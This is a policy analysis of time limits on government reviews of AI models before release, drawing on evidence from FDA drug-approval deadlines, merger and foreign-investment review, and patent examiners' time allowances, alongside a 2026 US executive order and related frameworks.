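# Time Limits on Government Reviews of AI Models Before Release: Evidence from Drug Approval, Merger Review and Investment Screening

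## What a timed review is and which AI reviews exist

A timed review is an official examination of a product or transaction that must end, or at least stop holding things up, within a set period. Drug regulators work this way, as do the officials who review mergers and foreign purchases of sensitive companies. The company knows roughly when it will be free to act, and the agency cannot set a case aside for years. However, the agency may run out of time before it understands what it is reviewing.

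Since 2023 a few governments have also begun to test advanced AI models before release, mostly by agreement with the developers. In June 2026 the United States set a time limit, asking developers of the most capable models for up to 30 days of access. Whether 30 days is sensible depends a good deal on how the rest of the review is set up.

### The parts of a review clock

The *review window* is the total time a government has to examine a product or deal before the company that submitted it (the *filer*) may go ahead. The *review clock* is the set of rules that start, pause, extend and end that window. Two systems that both specify 30 days can work quite differently, because length is only one of five choices a designer must make.

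The clock may start when the filer submits its papers or when the agency accepts them as complete, which can be weeks later. Many agencies can stop the clock while they wait for the filer to answer a question, so a 30-day review can take 70 calendar days. The *default at expiry* is what the rules prescribe if the agency has not decided when time runs out. In some systems the filer may go ahead, and in others it has to keep waiting. A *hard deadline* is a time limit that the agency loses something by missing, such as fee income or the power to act at all. A limit without such a consequence is closer to a target.

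The default matters because it determines what happens to products that an overworked agency has not yet judged. A backlog lets them through if the agency's silence counts as clearance, and blocks them if they must wait for a decision.

### Long reviews, careful reviews and correct decisions

The *thoroughness* of a review is how much of the relevant evidence it examines, and a long review is not necessarily thorough. Suppose a file sits in a queue for 250 days of a 300-day window and one official then works on it for the remaining 50. The file gets 50 person-days of attention, whereas six officials who start at once on a 30-day review can give it 180. A long review can also spend its time on the wrong material, for instance if officials read the filer's summary closely but never open the underlying data. Extra days only help if officials use them to examine evidence they haven't already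 looked at.

A thorough review can still reach the wrong answer if the evidence is misleading, and a careless one can reach the right answer by luck. A review can be wrong in two ways. A *false clearance* lets through something harmful that a better review would have stopped or changed. A *false objection* stops or delays something that was safe or beneficial. A mandatory 30-day wait is therefore a small false objection to every safe product it delays, even if the agency eventually clears them all.

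Error rates need some care, because one set of decisions can yield very different percentages. Take 100 filings, of which 10 are harmful. The agency stops 8 of the 10, and it also stops 9 of the 90 safe ones by mistake. It has cleared 2 harmful products out of 10, a false clearance rate of 20%. But it cleared 83 products in all, so an observer who looks only at what reached the market finds about 2.4% harmful and may think the agency is doing splendidly. On the other side, the agency wrongly stopped 10% of the safe products, yet 9 of its 17 objections (53%) were mistakes. A critic and a defender of this agency could each quote a true number. (The figures are invented.)

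In practice, errors are even harder to measure, because the agency has no list of which filings were harmful. False clearances tend to be discovered, because people get hurt and someone investigates. A safe product that never reached the market leaves much less evidence. Officials who are blamed for one kind of error and seldom hear of the other have a reason to lean towards caution, though a deadline with consequences for missing it pushes them the other way.

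### Drug approval, merger review and investment screening

Timed AI review is too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence on what time limits do must come from older kinds of government review.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its clinical trials. Since 1992 the agency has collected fees from these companies and in return committed to deciding most applications by set dates. Researchers can look up when the FDA decided on a drug and what later happened to it, so drug approval is the best setting for studying whether hurried decisions turn out worse.

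Companies planning a large American merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days, which is also the length of the review window for AI models. If the agencies neither ask for more information nor go to court, the companies may complete the deal.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. Its work is the closest match in subject to government review of AI models because some of the evidence is secret and several of the same departments take part. Filers have also had decades to learn how to manage its deadlines.

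AI models can change more easily during a review than drugs or deals can, which limits how far lessons from those reviews apply. A drug remains the same molecule throughout its review, and a deal's terms are set in a contract. Companies do amend applications and renegotiate deals, but the agency learns of the changes and can often take more time. An AI developer can retrain a model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools within weeks, so government testers may spend most of the review on a version that is never released to the public. If the final version arrives ten days before release, they have only ten days to test it, even if the rules allow for a longer review.

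AI reviews also differ from drug reviews in who produces the evidence. FDA reviewers reanalyse data and inspect trial sites, but they mostly read the results of trials that the company ran over several years before the clock started. Government AI testers mostly run their own tests, even when the developer shares its results. They spend part of the window getting access to work, adapting the test software and learning how to get the model's best performance. After one week they may have no usable results, whereas a drug reviewer could at least have read a summary. This suggests that very short windows do more damage in AI than in the older systems, but that is an inference from how the work is organised, and no one has measured it. Findings about how people behave under deadline pressure, such as a habit of leaving decisions to the last days, seem more likely to apply to AI reviews than findings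 about how many days a good review takes.

The FDA can refuse a drug, the competition agencies can sue to stop a merger, and the President can block a foreign purchase. The American AI review, at least on paper, gives the government no comparable power to stop a model's release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure, but one section deals with the release of new models. In that section, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things, in consultation with other officials.

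One was a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and several others. Only cyber capability counts, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

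The other was a voluntary framework. Developers can use it to ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, with the stated purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The time limit applies to the government's access, which developers would provide "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" the model to other trusted partners.

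This is a rather odd way to time a review. The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a developer that gave the NSA only a few days would still comply with the wording. The window runs back from a date that the developer picks, and it shrinks if the developer launches earlier than planned. It also ends when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Officials might keep learning about the model between the two releases, but the order has no rule about that period. It also doesn't provide for a pause when access breaks down or the developer swaps in a new version.

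The order gives the government access to a model for a limited time but provides for no decision when that time expires. Officials neither approve nor refuse the model, and they need not give the developer a written finding. The only official determination is whether a model is covered, and it has no time limit. Under another clause, the section cannot be read as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A general clause near the end denies everyone any right enforceable in court, so neither a developer facing delays nor anyone concerned about a careless review could use the order to sue. Because the agency has no decision to make after its review, it cannot make one late. Strictly speaking, it also cannot wrongly clear a model or wrongly object to one, though it can still miss a problem.

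The 30 days replaced a 90-day review period that the administration had considered earlier, according to Mondaq, which carries legal briefings. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that the earlier version would have been mandatory.

### How voluntary the arrangement is

Government access to a model can matter even without a decision on its release, because the government has other powers and developers know it. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described them as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further, saying the controls removed both models from public access.

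Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, considers this licensing in effect. It describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat that OpenAI understood.

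The dates and OpenAI's own statement are reliable. The motive is a plausible guess based on timing, and the think tank itself acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. All of this also happened before the framework was final. The GPT-5.6 episode is still useful evidence about time limits. The wait ended when officials reportedly gave the go-ahead, twelve days after the limited preview, rather than when a set period expired. If they had not responded by day 30, or by day 60, no public rule would have settled whether OpenAI could release the model.

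### The unpublished framework

The framework that was supposed to fill in such details is secret. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official told reporters that it was complete by the deadline at the start of August, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Leading developers met at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but that the public did not learn which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Forlini (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the White House had no plans to publish the text.

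Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, went to court on 1 September to get it. As Allen (2026) sets out in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group wanted the framework itself, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme. A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks. Nearly everything of interest was blacked out, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-October the text was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that outsiders could not settle, among them which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Adam Conner also wrote the think-tank article on de facto licensing, so these are not two independent critics.)

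Nothing had changed by early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the accompanying index. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full.

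The index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026, which is short for rules that have to cover confidentiality, access, testing and the choice of partners. Another 28 records are messages to AI labs, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. So the government has treated at least one model as covered, and it was clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI's limited preview. The two may be connected, although the government names neither the companies nor the models.

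The order is therefore the only official text available for judging the American time limit. The seven pages might contain a rule for when the limit starts, a provision for pausing it or a procedure for disagreements, but they might equally well repeat the order and add a nondisclosure agreement.

### Testing bodies in the United States and Britain

Separately from the executive order, American officials also see models early through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It tests models for security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. In late May 2026, Tech Jack Solutions counted five such agreements. The order does not mention CAISI by name, but it gives the standards institute a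 consulting role and puts the NSA in charge of deciding what is covered, so a developer might have to deal with two groups of government testers.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too depends on developers for access and has no power to stop a release. Neither body publishes a standard review window. In November 2024, the two institutes published a joint report on their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They cautioned that they had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have broadened their findings. The report does not establish what they would have found with another month.

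### China's filing requirement

China comes closest to requiring government approval before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The review focuses on what the service will write, especially about politics. Companies test their own systems with long lists of questions, including some the system should refuse, and officials then ask their own. By the end of 2024, the regulator had completed filings for 302 services.

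The measures set no time limit. They refer to an earlier rule on recommendation algorithms, which gives regulators 30 working days to record a complete filing, but in practice the examination of a generative model is separate and takes longer. The regulator publishes which services have passed but not how long each one waited, so the only evidence on processing times comes from anecdotes and practitioners' estimates, which tend to be several months. One employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time without a clear reason, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months. That company's experience may not be typical, since it failed once. Unlike in the United States, the default is that a company that hears nothing from the regulator does not launch.

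### Disclosure laws and voluntary pledges

In the United States, California and New York require disclosure rather than review. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, takes broadly the same approach. Neither law requires an official to examine a model before release, so there is no review window. Incident reports do have deadlines, but these apply to the company.

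On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment's four points, which centre on internal controls over a model's capabilities and alignment, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase, and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

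The commitment had no dates until a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule and lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, as the signatory. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first compliance meeting of its independent board committee.

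An auditor with good access could eventually learn more about a model than government testers do in a month, but the companies have only promised to hire one. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline, and the schedule does not make any release depend on their work. A company could therefore sign the contract on 31 December and release a new model the next day.

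## Whether to set a hard deadline: the record of drug approval

American officials who test AI models face no penalty for working slowly, except that the developer may release the model before they finish. By contrast, the FDA has risked losing a large part of its budget since 1992 if it decides too many drug applications late. Researchers have studied its deadlines more closely than those of any other product regulator. They mostly agree that the deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions, but disagree about whether this harmed patients, partly because they compared different things.

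### Fees in exchange for speed

By the late 1980s the FDA took about 2.6 years to review a typical new drug, according to research cited by Grabowski and Wang in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* AIDS activists were demanding faster access to treatments, and drug companies wanted to start selling sooner. This pressure led to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies would pay a fee with each application ($100,000 for one with clinical data in the first year, $573,500 by 2004), plus yearly charges for products and factories. In return, the FDA would spend the money on drug reviews and act on 90% of applications within set times.

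Those times were 12 months for a standard application and 6 months for a priority drug, meaning one that promises a significant advance over existing treatments. After Congress renewed the Act in 1997, the standard limit fell to 10 months. (Since 2012 the FDA has counted both periods, for entirely new drugs, from the end of a 60-day filing check.)

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) explains that the FDA has "acted on" an application, and so met its deadline, once it sends the company a letter that either approves the drug or lists what is wrong with the application. A reviewer with doubts can therefore meet the deadline by sending the application back. If the company does more work and resubmits, the drug can easily take longer than 10 months to reach the market, even if the FDA never misses a deadline.

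No law obliges the FDA to decide any particular application on time, and a single late decision has no penalty as long as nine in ten are on time. But the FDA's power to collect fees lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that Congress has linked renewal to the agency's record on deadlines. In 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, so reviewers could lose their jobs after a run of late decisions.

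The target gives managers a reason to hurry an application in its eleventh month out of twelve, because it can still count towards the 90%. Once an application misses the deadline, it counts as late whether it takes another week or another year, so a manager who cares about the target will turn to files that can still be on time.

FDA officials denied that they worked this way. Janet Woodcock, then the head of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" in 2008 and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Early that year, the official in charge of new drug reviews had told managers they could miss a deadline if necessary. That permission has little bearing on the approvals of the previous fifteen years, which most of the research covers.

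### Faster reviews and more reviewers

Reviews got much faster. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) estimates that approval times fell by about 42% between 1991 and 2002, from 24.2 months to 14.2. The Wall Street Journal's figures, 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001, are higher but fall by about the same proportion. Approval times had already been falling by about 2% a year before the Act, so some of the decline would have happened anyway. The paper attributes about two-thirds of the decline to the Act and finds that much of the Act's effect came in the first five years.

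However, the Act introduced the money and the deadlines together, so it is hard to tell which sped up reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. This effect was visible several years before the Act. They also tested whether the Act had any effect beyond paying for staff, and Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, called the results "unrevealing" in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003).

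The figure of 3.3 months can't hold indefinitely. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, which at that rate would have cut reviews by nearly four years, more than their entire length. But extra staff probably explain a good part of the improvement, and nobody knows quite how much the deadlines contributed. Carpenter later said that Congress would do better to rely less on deadlines and more on hiring.

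### Approvals in the last two months

If rushing reviews does damage, it should show up among the drugs that the FDA approved just before the deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) covered the 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, comparing the 97 approved in the last two months before the deadline with the other 216. The agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in those two months as at other times. This concentration of decisions just before a deadline is called *bunching*.

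They then counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or acquired a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Of the 97 near-deadline drugs, 14 had such a problem, compared with 7 of the other 216.

Those counts give rates of 14.4% and 3.2%, so the near-deadline drugs were about 4.5 times as likely to go wrong. Drug safety researchers often use an odds ratio instead, which divides the drugs with a problem by the drugs without one in each group and then compares the two results:

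(14 ÷ 83) ÷ (7 ÷ 209) = 0.169 ÷ 0.0335 ≈ 5.0

This odds ratio is crude because it doesn't adjust for differences between the drugs. It is also imprecise because it depends on only 21 problem drugs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13. If three of the near-deadline problem drugs belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall to 2.8. The result therefore depends heavily on accurate dates and complete lists of warnings, and the FDA said that Carpenter's team had neither.

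### The FDA's objections and the revised figures

The FDA reported that its approval dates differed from the study's and that its staff could not reproduce the numbers. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and two colleagues set out the objections in a letter to the journal. Carpenter accepted some of them. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he published his raw data with a 151-page memo in which he admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings". That is a large share of the total of 21. He added that the FDA had missed many too.

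The corrections weakened the result considerably but did not eliminate it. In the revised data, which run to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a severe problem (about 13 drugs), compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). The crude odds ratio fell from 5.0 to about 3.4, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 8, almost entirely because the rate in the comparison group rose from 3% to 5%.

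The FDA and Carpenter also disagreed about which drugs were approved near a deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data, under a third of drugs were approved that close to the deadline.

Both may be right if they were counting from different dates. A resubmitted application gets a new deadline, so the FDA would count a drug approved at the end of its second round as approved at its deadline. In Carpenter's later work, and probably in this study too, the months run from the first submission, which puts the same drug in the comparison group. That group would then mix drugs approved early with drugs that the FDA had sent back and reviewed again. Part of the difference in safety might come from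 the extra round of review that some of the comparison drugs had, rather than from haste before a deadline.

### The larger study

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, with a better test of timing and a larger sample of 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the hazard of approval, meaning how likely the agency was to approve a drug that was still waiting. A count of approvals per month would be misleading because far fewer drugs are still waiting in month 14 than in month 6.

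For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, they found that the approval rate among drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and that it fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before the Act, approvals had if anything been less likely in month six. The drop after the deadline was uneven, since the estimates for months seven and nine were also high.

Standard drugs provide better evidence because their deadline moved. While it was 12 months, approvals clustered in the twelfth month. When it became 10 months, approvals rose sharply in the tenth month and fell in the twelfth. Neither month had stood out before 1993. It is hard to see how the drugs themselves could explain a peak that moved with the deadline, so the deadline almost certainly caused it. However, the drop after the 10-month deadline was less steep than the drop after the 12-month one.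 Approval was about twice as likely just before the 10-month deadline as just after it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It controlled for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, and they had more safety alerts. Companies also discontinued more of these drugs' dosage forms, but that difference (odds ratio 1.54) could easily be due to chance.

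The figure of 6.92 is imprecise because few drugs ever leave the market for safety reasons. The standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to 32, so the figure is reasonable evidence that near-deadline drugs did worse but very poor evidence of how much worse.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when officials settle the wording of the label and take outside advice. Officials use the label to turn known risks into warnings that doctors can act on. If they rush it, the FDA may have to add a black-box warning later, even if reviewers read every trial correctly. In 2003, health department inspectors surveyed FDA staff, who complained of too little time to debate applications. The inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

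Some statistical evidence supports this explanation. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those with deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that the FDA consults about difficult applications. Within the deadline years, drugs approved near their deadlines seemed less likely to get a committee review than drugs approved at other times, but the difference was significant in only one of two models. In a sample of 26 meetings about new drugs in 2008, committees discussed the label at every one, and only two of the discussions were cursory. But nobody has traced particular drugs from a missed meeting to a weak label to an injured patient, and Carpenter and colleagues say they have not tested this explanation.

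### Whether haste caused the harm

Drugs approved near the deadline might turn out worse even if nobody hurried, because the FDA doesn't choose approval dates at random. Reviewers might finish an easy application in eight months and argue about a worrying one until the twelfth month.

The 15% and 5% problem rates in Carpenter's revised data could arise even if the deadline did no harm. Suppose the FDA approves 80 straightforward drugs and 20 difficult ones, and that 5% of the straightforward drugs and 20% of the difficult ones later cause serious problems, however long the review takes. The FDA approves 70 of the straightforward drugs early, and the other 10 near the deadline along with all 20 difficult ones. The early group then has a problem rate of 5%. The near-deadline group has an expected 0.5 problems among its straightforward drugs and 4 among its difficult ones, or 4.5 out of 30,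 which is 15%.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this problem through adjustments in their main model. They also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and made a comparison with drugs approved in the equivalent months before the Act. They report that these checks supported their result. But researchers can only match drugs on what the records contain, and priority status is a poor guide to how worried a reviewer was. Two drugs for the same disease may look identical in the data even though one has an ambiguous liver result in its main trial, which is the sort of problem that keeps a review open until month twelve. The comparison with earlier decades doesn't settle the question either, because there was no deadline then to push difficult cases into a particular month.

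Selection could also hide some of the harm. The FDA may miss the deadline on the most troubling applications or return them to the company. Any that it eventually approves are counted in the comparison group and make it look worse, which narrows the gap. It isn't obvious which of the two effects is larger.

*Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2011 study by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argues that the study omits obvious confounding variables and contains several clear errors. In the comment's own regressions, with corrected data and more variables, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli and Lanthier had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so the two sides had argued before. The comment's result is a strong reason not to quote 6.92 as an established fact. It is much weaker evidence that deadlines are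 harmless, because with so few problem drugs, adding a couple of variables can widen the confidence interval until it includes no effect, even if there is a real one.

Neither side has evidence about the drugs that the FDA turned down. Records of them are patchy, so Carpenter and colleagues left them out. They also note that a rejection before the deadline carries much less risk to the agency's reputation and often hands the work back to the company. A reviewer who runs out of time may therefore send back a good drug, and these studies would not detect it because they measure only mistaken approvals. If hurried reviewers also make more mistaken rejections, a deadline meant to speed up access makes some patients wait longer.

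### Safety under the law as a whole

Other researchers asked more broadly whether new drugs became more dangerous after 1992, and several concluded that they had not. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, compared drugs from before and after the Act and found no change in the share that companies later withdrew. Philipson and colleagues, who studied 662 drugs approved between 1979 and 2002, put that share at 2–3% in both periods.

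Withdrawals are so rare that comparing their rates before and after the 1992 Act could miss a moderate increase in danger. Suppose 330 drugs were approved before the Act and 330 after it, and the true withdrawal rate rose from 2% to 3%. On average, the first group would have about 7 withdrawals and the second about 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Grabowski and Wang (2008) used a more sensitive measure, the number of serious adverse reactions reported to the FDA in a drug's launch year and the two years after it. They studied drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002. Novel drugs had more reports. So did drugs that reached America soon after their first launch abroad, presumably because American regulators had less foreign experience to learn from. After allowing for these and other factors, they found that the length of the FDA's review made no difference to the number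 of reports.

Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, concluded the opposite, that faster reviews went with more serious reactions. An earlier paper of hers had found the same for the fall in review times between 1990 and 1995. AHRQ, the government's health research agency, publicised a finding of this kind in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, and added that the risk must be weighed against a drug's benefits. Both Olson and the researchers who disagree with her rely on voluntary reports of reactions, and a widely used drug will collect more of these whether or not it is dangerous. The results therefore depend on how researchers adjust for a drug's use and novelty, which may be why they disagree.

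A short review is not necessarily a rushed one. In month six, a priority drug is at its deadline and a standard drug is still months from its own, but drugs approved then look the same in a study of total review time. Grabowski and Wang could therefore be right that the length of a review doesn't matter, and Carpenter could still be right about the last two months before the deadline.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and counted withdrawals, new black-box warnings and FDA safety communications. About a third of the products (71) had at least one such event. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the event rate of other products, but those reviewed in less than 200 days had about half the rate of the rest.

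If speed itself were the problem, we would expect the opposite. The result fits the idea that pressure near the deadline causes the harm, but it also fits the selection argument, since the FDA can finish quickly when the evidence is clear and will take until the last day when it isn't. Still, these were mostly later drugs than Carpenter's and the outcome measure was broader, so the difference between near-deadline drugs and the rest does not seem to come from one faulty dataset.

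Even if the Act led to the approval of a few more harmful drugs, patients also got the good ones sooner. Philipson and colleagues compared the two effects. They estimated that faster review was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to companies and consumers, which they converted into 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound on the harm was about 56,000 years of life, assuming that the Act was responsible for every later withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) gives the upper bound as $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The full analysis appeared in a journal in 2008.

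The margin is thinner than those figures suggest. The economists calculated the 180,000 years of life from sales data, not from observing how long patients lived. They used the sales data to estimate a dollar value, then divided it by $100,000 for each year of life. They also mention a value of $300,000, which would shrink the gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 years, and the lower end of that range is barely above the harm.

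The estimate of harm also relies on voluntary reports, which miss many injuries. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If only a tenth of the lower number died, and each lost 16 years of life, roughly what the economists assumed for a Vioxx death, the total would be about 140,000 years. That is more than twice their upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs together. No one knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, so it may be unfair to blame the Act for this harm. But the harm from one widely used product can evidently determine whether the whole policy looks like a success.

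These calculations also cover the Act as a whole. Someone deciding whether to set a hard deadline needs to know what the FDA would have achieved with the same fees but no penalty for lateness, and no study shows that.

### Penalties for lateness in an AI review

The evidence on timing will probably carry over to AI, because it shows how officials respond to targets. If a testing body loses money whenever its reports are late, it will try to deliver them on time, and many will arrive in the last few days before the deadline, a pattern that auditors can look for. The work that comes last is likely to suffer most. In drug review, that was writing the label and getting outside advice. In an AI review, it might be repeating a surprising test, asking an outside specialist what the result means, or explaining a weakness to the developer well enough for its engineers to fix it. Odds ratios from drug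 reviews that take six to twelve months can't be used to estimate how much harm this would do in a 30-day test of a model.

A penalty for lateness also works differently when the agency has no power to refuse approval. An FDA reviewer who is unsure about a drug can keep it off the market by sending the application back. AI testers can't hold up a release under Executive Order 14409, so fining their agency for a late report would not bring any model to the public sooner and would only give the testers another reason to stop early.

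The case for a deadline is stronger where a company is waiting for an official's decision, such as the ruling on whether a model is covered, the clearance of trusted partners, or the go-ahead that OpenAI seems to have awaited for GPT-5.6. A time limit with some consequence for missing it could prevent long waits without an answer. But officials in a hurry might declare a dangerous model not covered, and it would then skip the review.

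Even there, a budget cut is probably the wrong penalty. Carpenter and colleagues note that it can make a slow agency slower, and a small testing body that lost a few specialists might fall further behind the following year. A 90% on-time target would also give erratic results with so few cases. A body that reviews ten models a year would pass with one late report and fail with two, and a developer's server trouble could be enough to cause the second.

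A milder rule is to fund enough testers first, then require officials who miss a deadline to explain in writing what they have not yet tested and when they expect to finish. Nobody has compared such a rule with the FDA's system, so its advantage is a guess. But it would let testers take longer over the one model in ten that worries them, about as much leeway as Congress gave the FDA in 1992.

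## How long the window should be

A review needs a planned length even if officials face no penalty for overrunning it. The drug studies are little help in choosing that length, because they mostly concern when in the window the FDA decided, and in Grabowski and Wang's data the total review time did not predict harm. Better evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where two researchers compared how the same officials worked with more and with fewer hours per case.

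### What patent examiners cut when they have less time

An American patent application can take several years to reach a final decision, but the examiner spends only about 19 hours on it. In that time the examiner reads the application, searches for similar earlier inventions, writes up any objections and deals with the applicant's replies. The Patent Office sets the hours according to the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10–15%. For patents on artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours per application and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4.

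In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, comparing each examiner's decisions with that examiner's earlier ones. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not have received easier cases.

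Patent examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 had about half as much time per application, and their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The average grant rate was 68%, and the 10-point estimate accounts for years of experience. They also seemed to search less. The share of earlier work cited in their granted patents that was found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

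Patent examiners with less time made fewer objections about obviousness, but they rejected applications for lack of novelty about as often as before. Showing that an invention is obvious is the hardest part of the job, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Showing that it isn't new takes only one earlier document that covers all of it.

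Granting more patents is not necessarily a mistake, so Frakes and Wasserman looked up what happened to the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar rules but spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 points less likely to pass in both places than those they granted at GS-7. This is a fall in the average for all granted patents, and the extra ones were probably much worse. Suppose an examiner with plenty of time grants 55 applications out of 100, and half of those inventions also pass abroad. With half the time, the examiner grants 70, of which 43% pass abroad. The number that pass abroad has risen from 27.5 to about 30, so only two or three of the 15 extra patents were good enough for the other offices. (Only the 7-point fall comes from the study.)

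Promotion changes more than the time examiners have. At the top two steps, examiners gain the authority to sign off some or all of their own work, and they might grant more because their work is checked less. But earlier promotions, which bring no such authority, also raised grant rates. Examiners who stayed on a grade for several years also tended to become stricter again, which is hard to explain if less checking had made them lax. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors might still have informally supervised less closely after each promotion.

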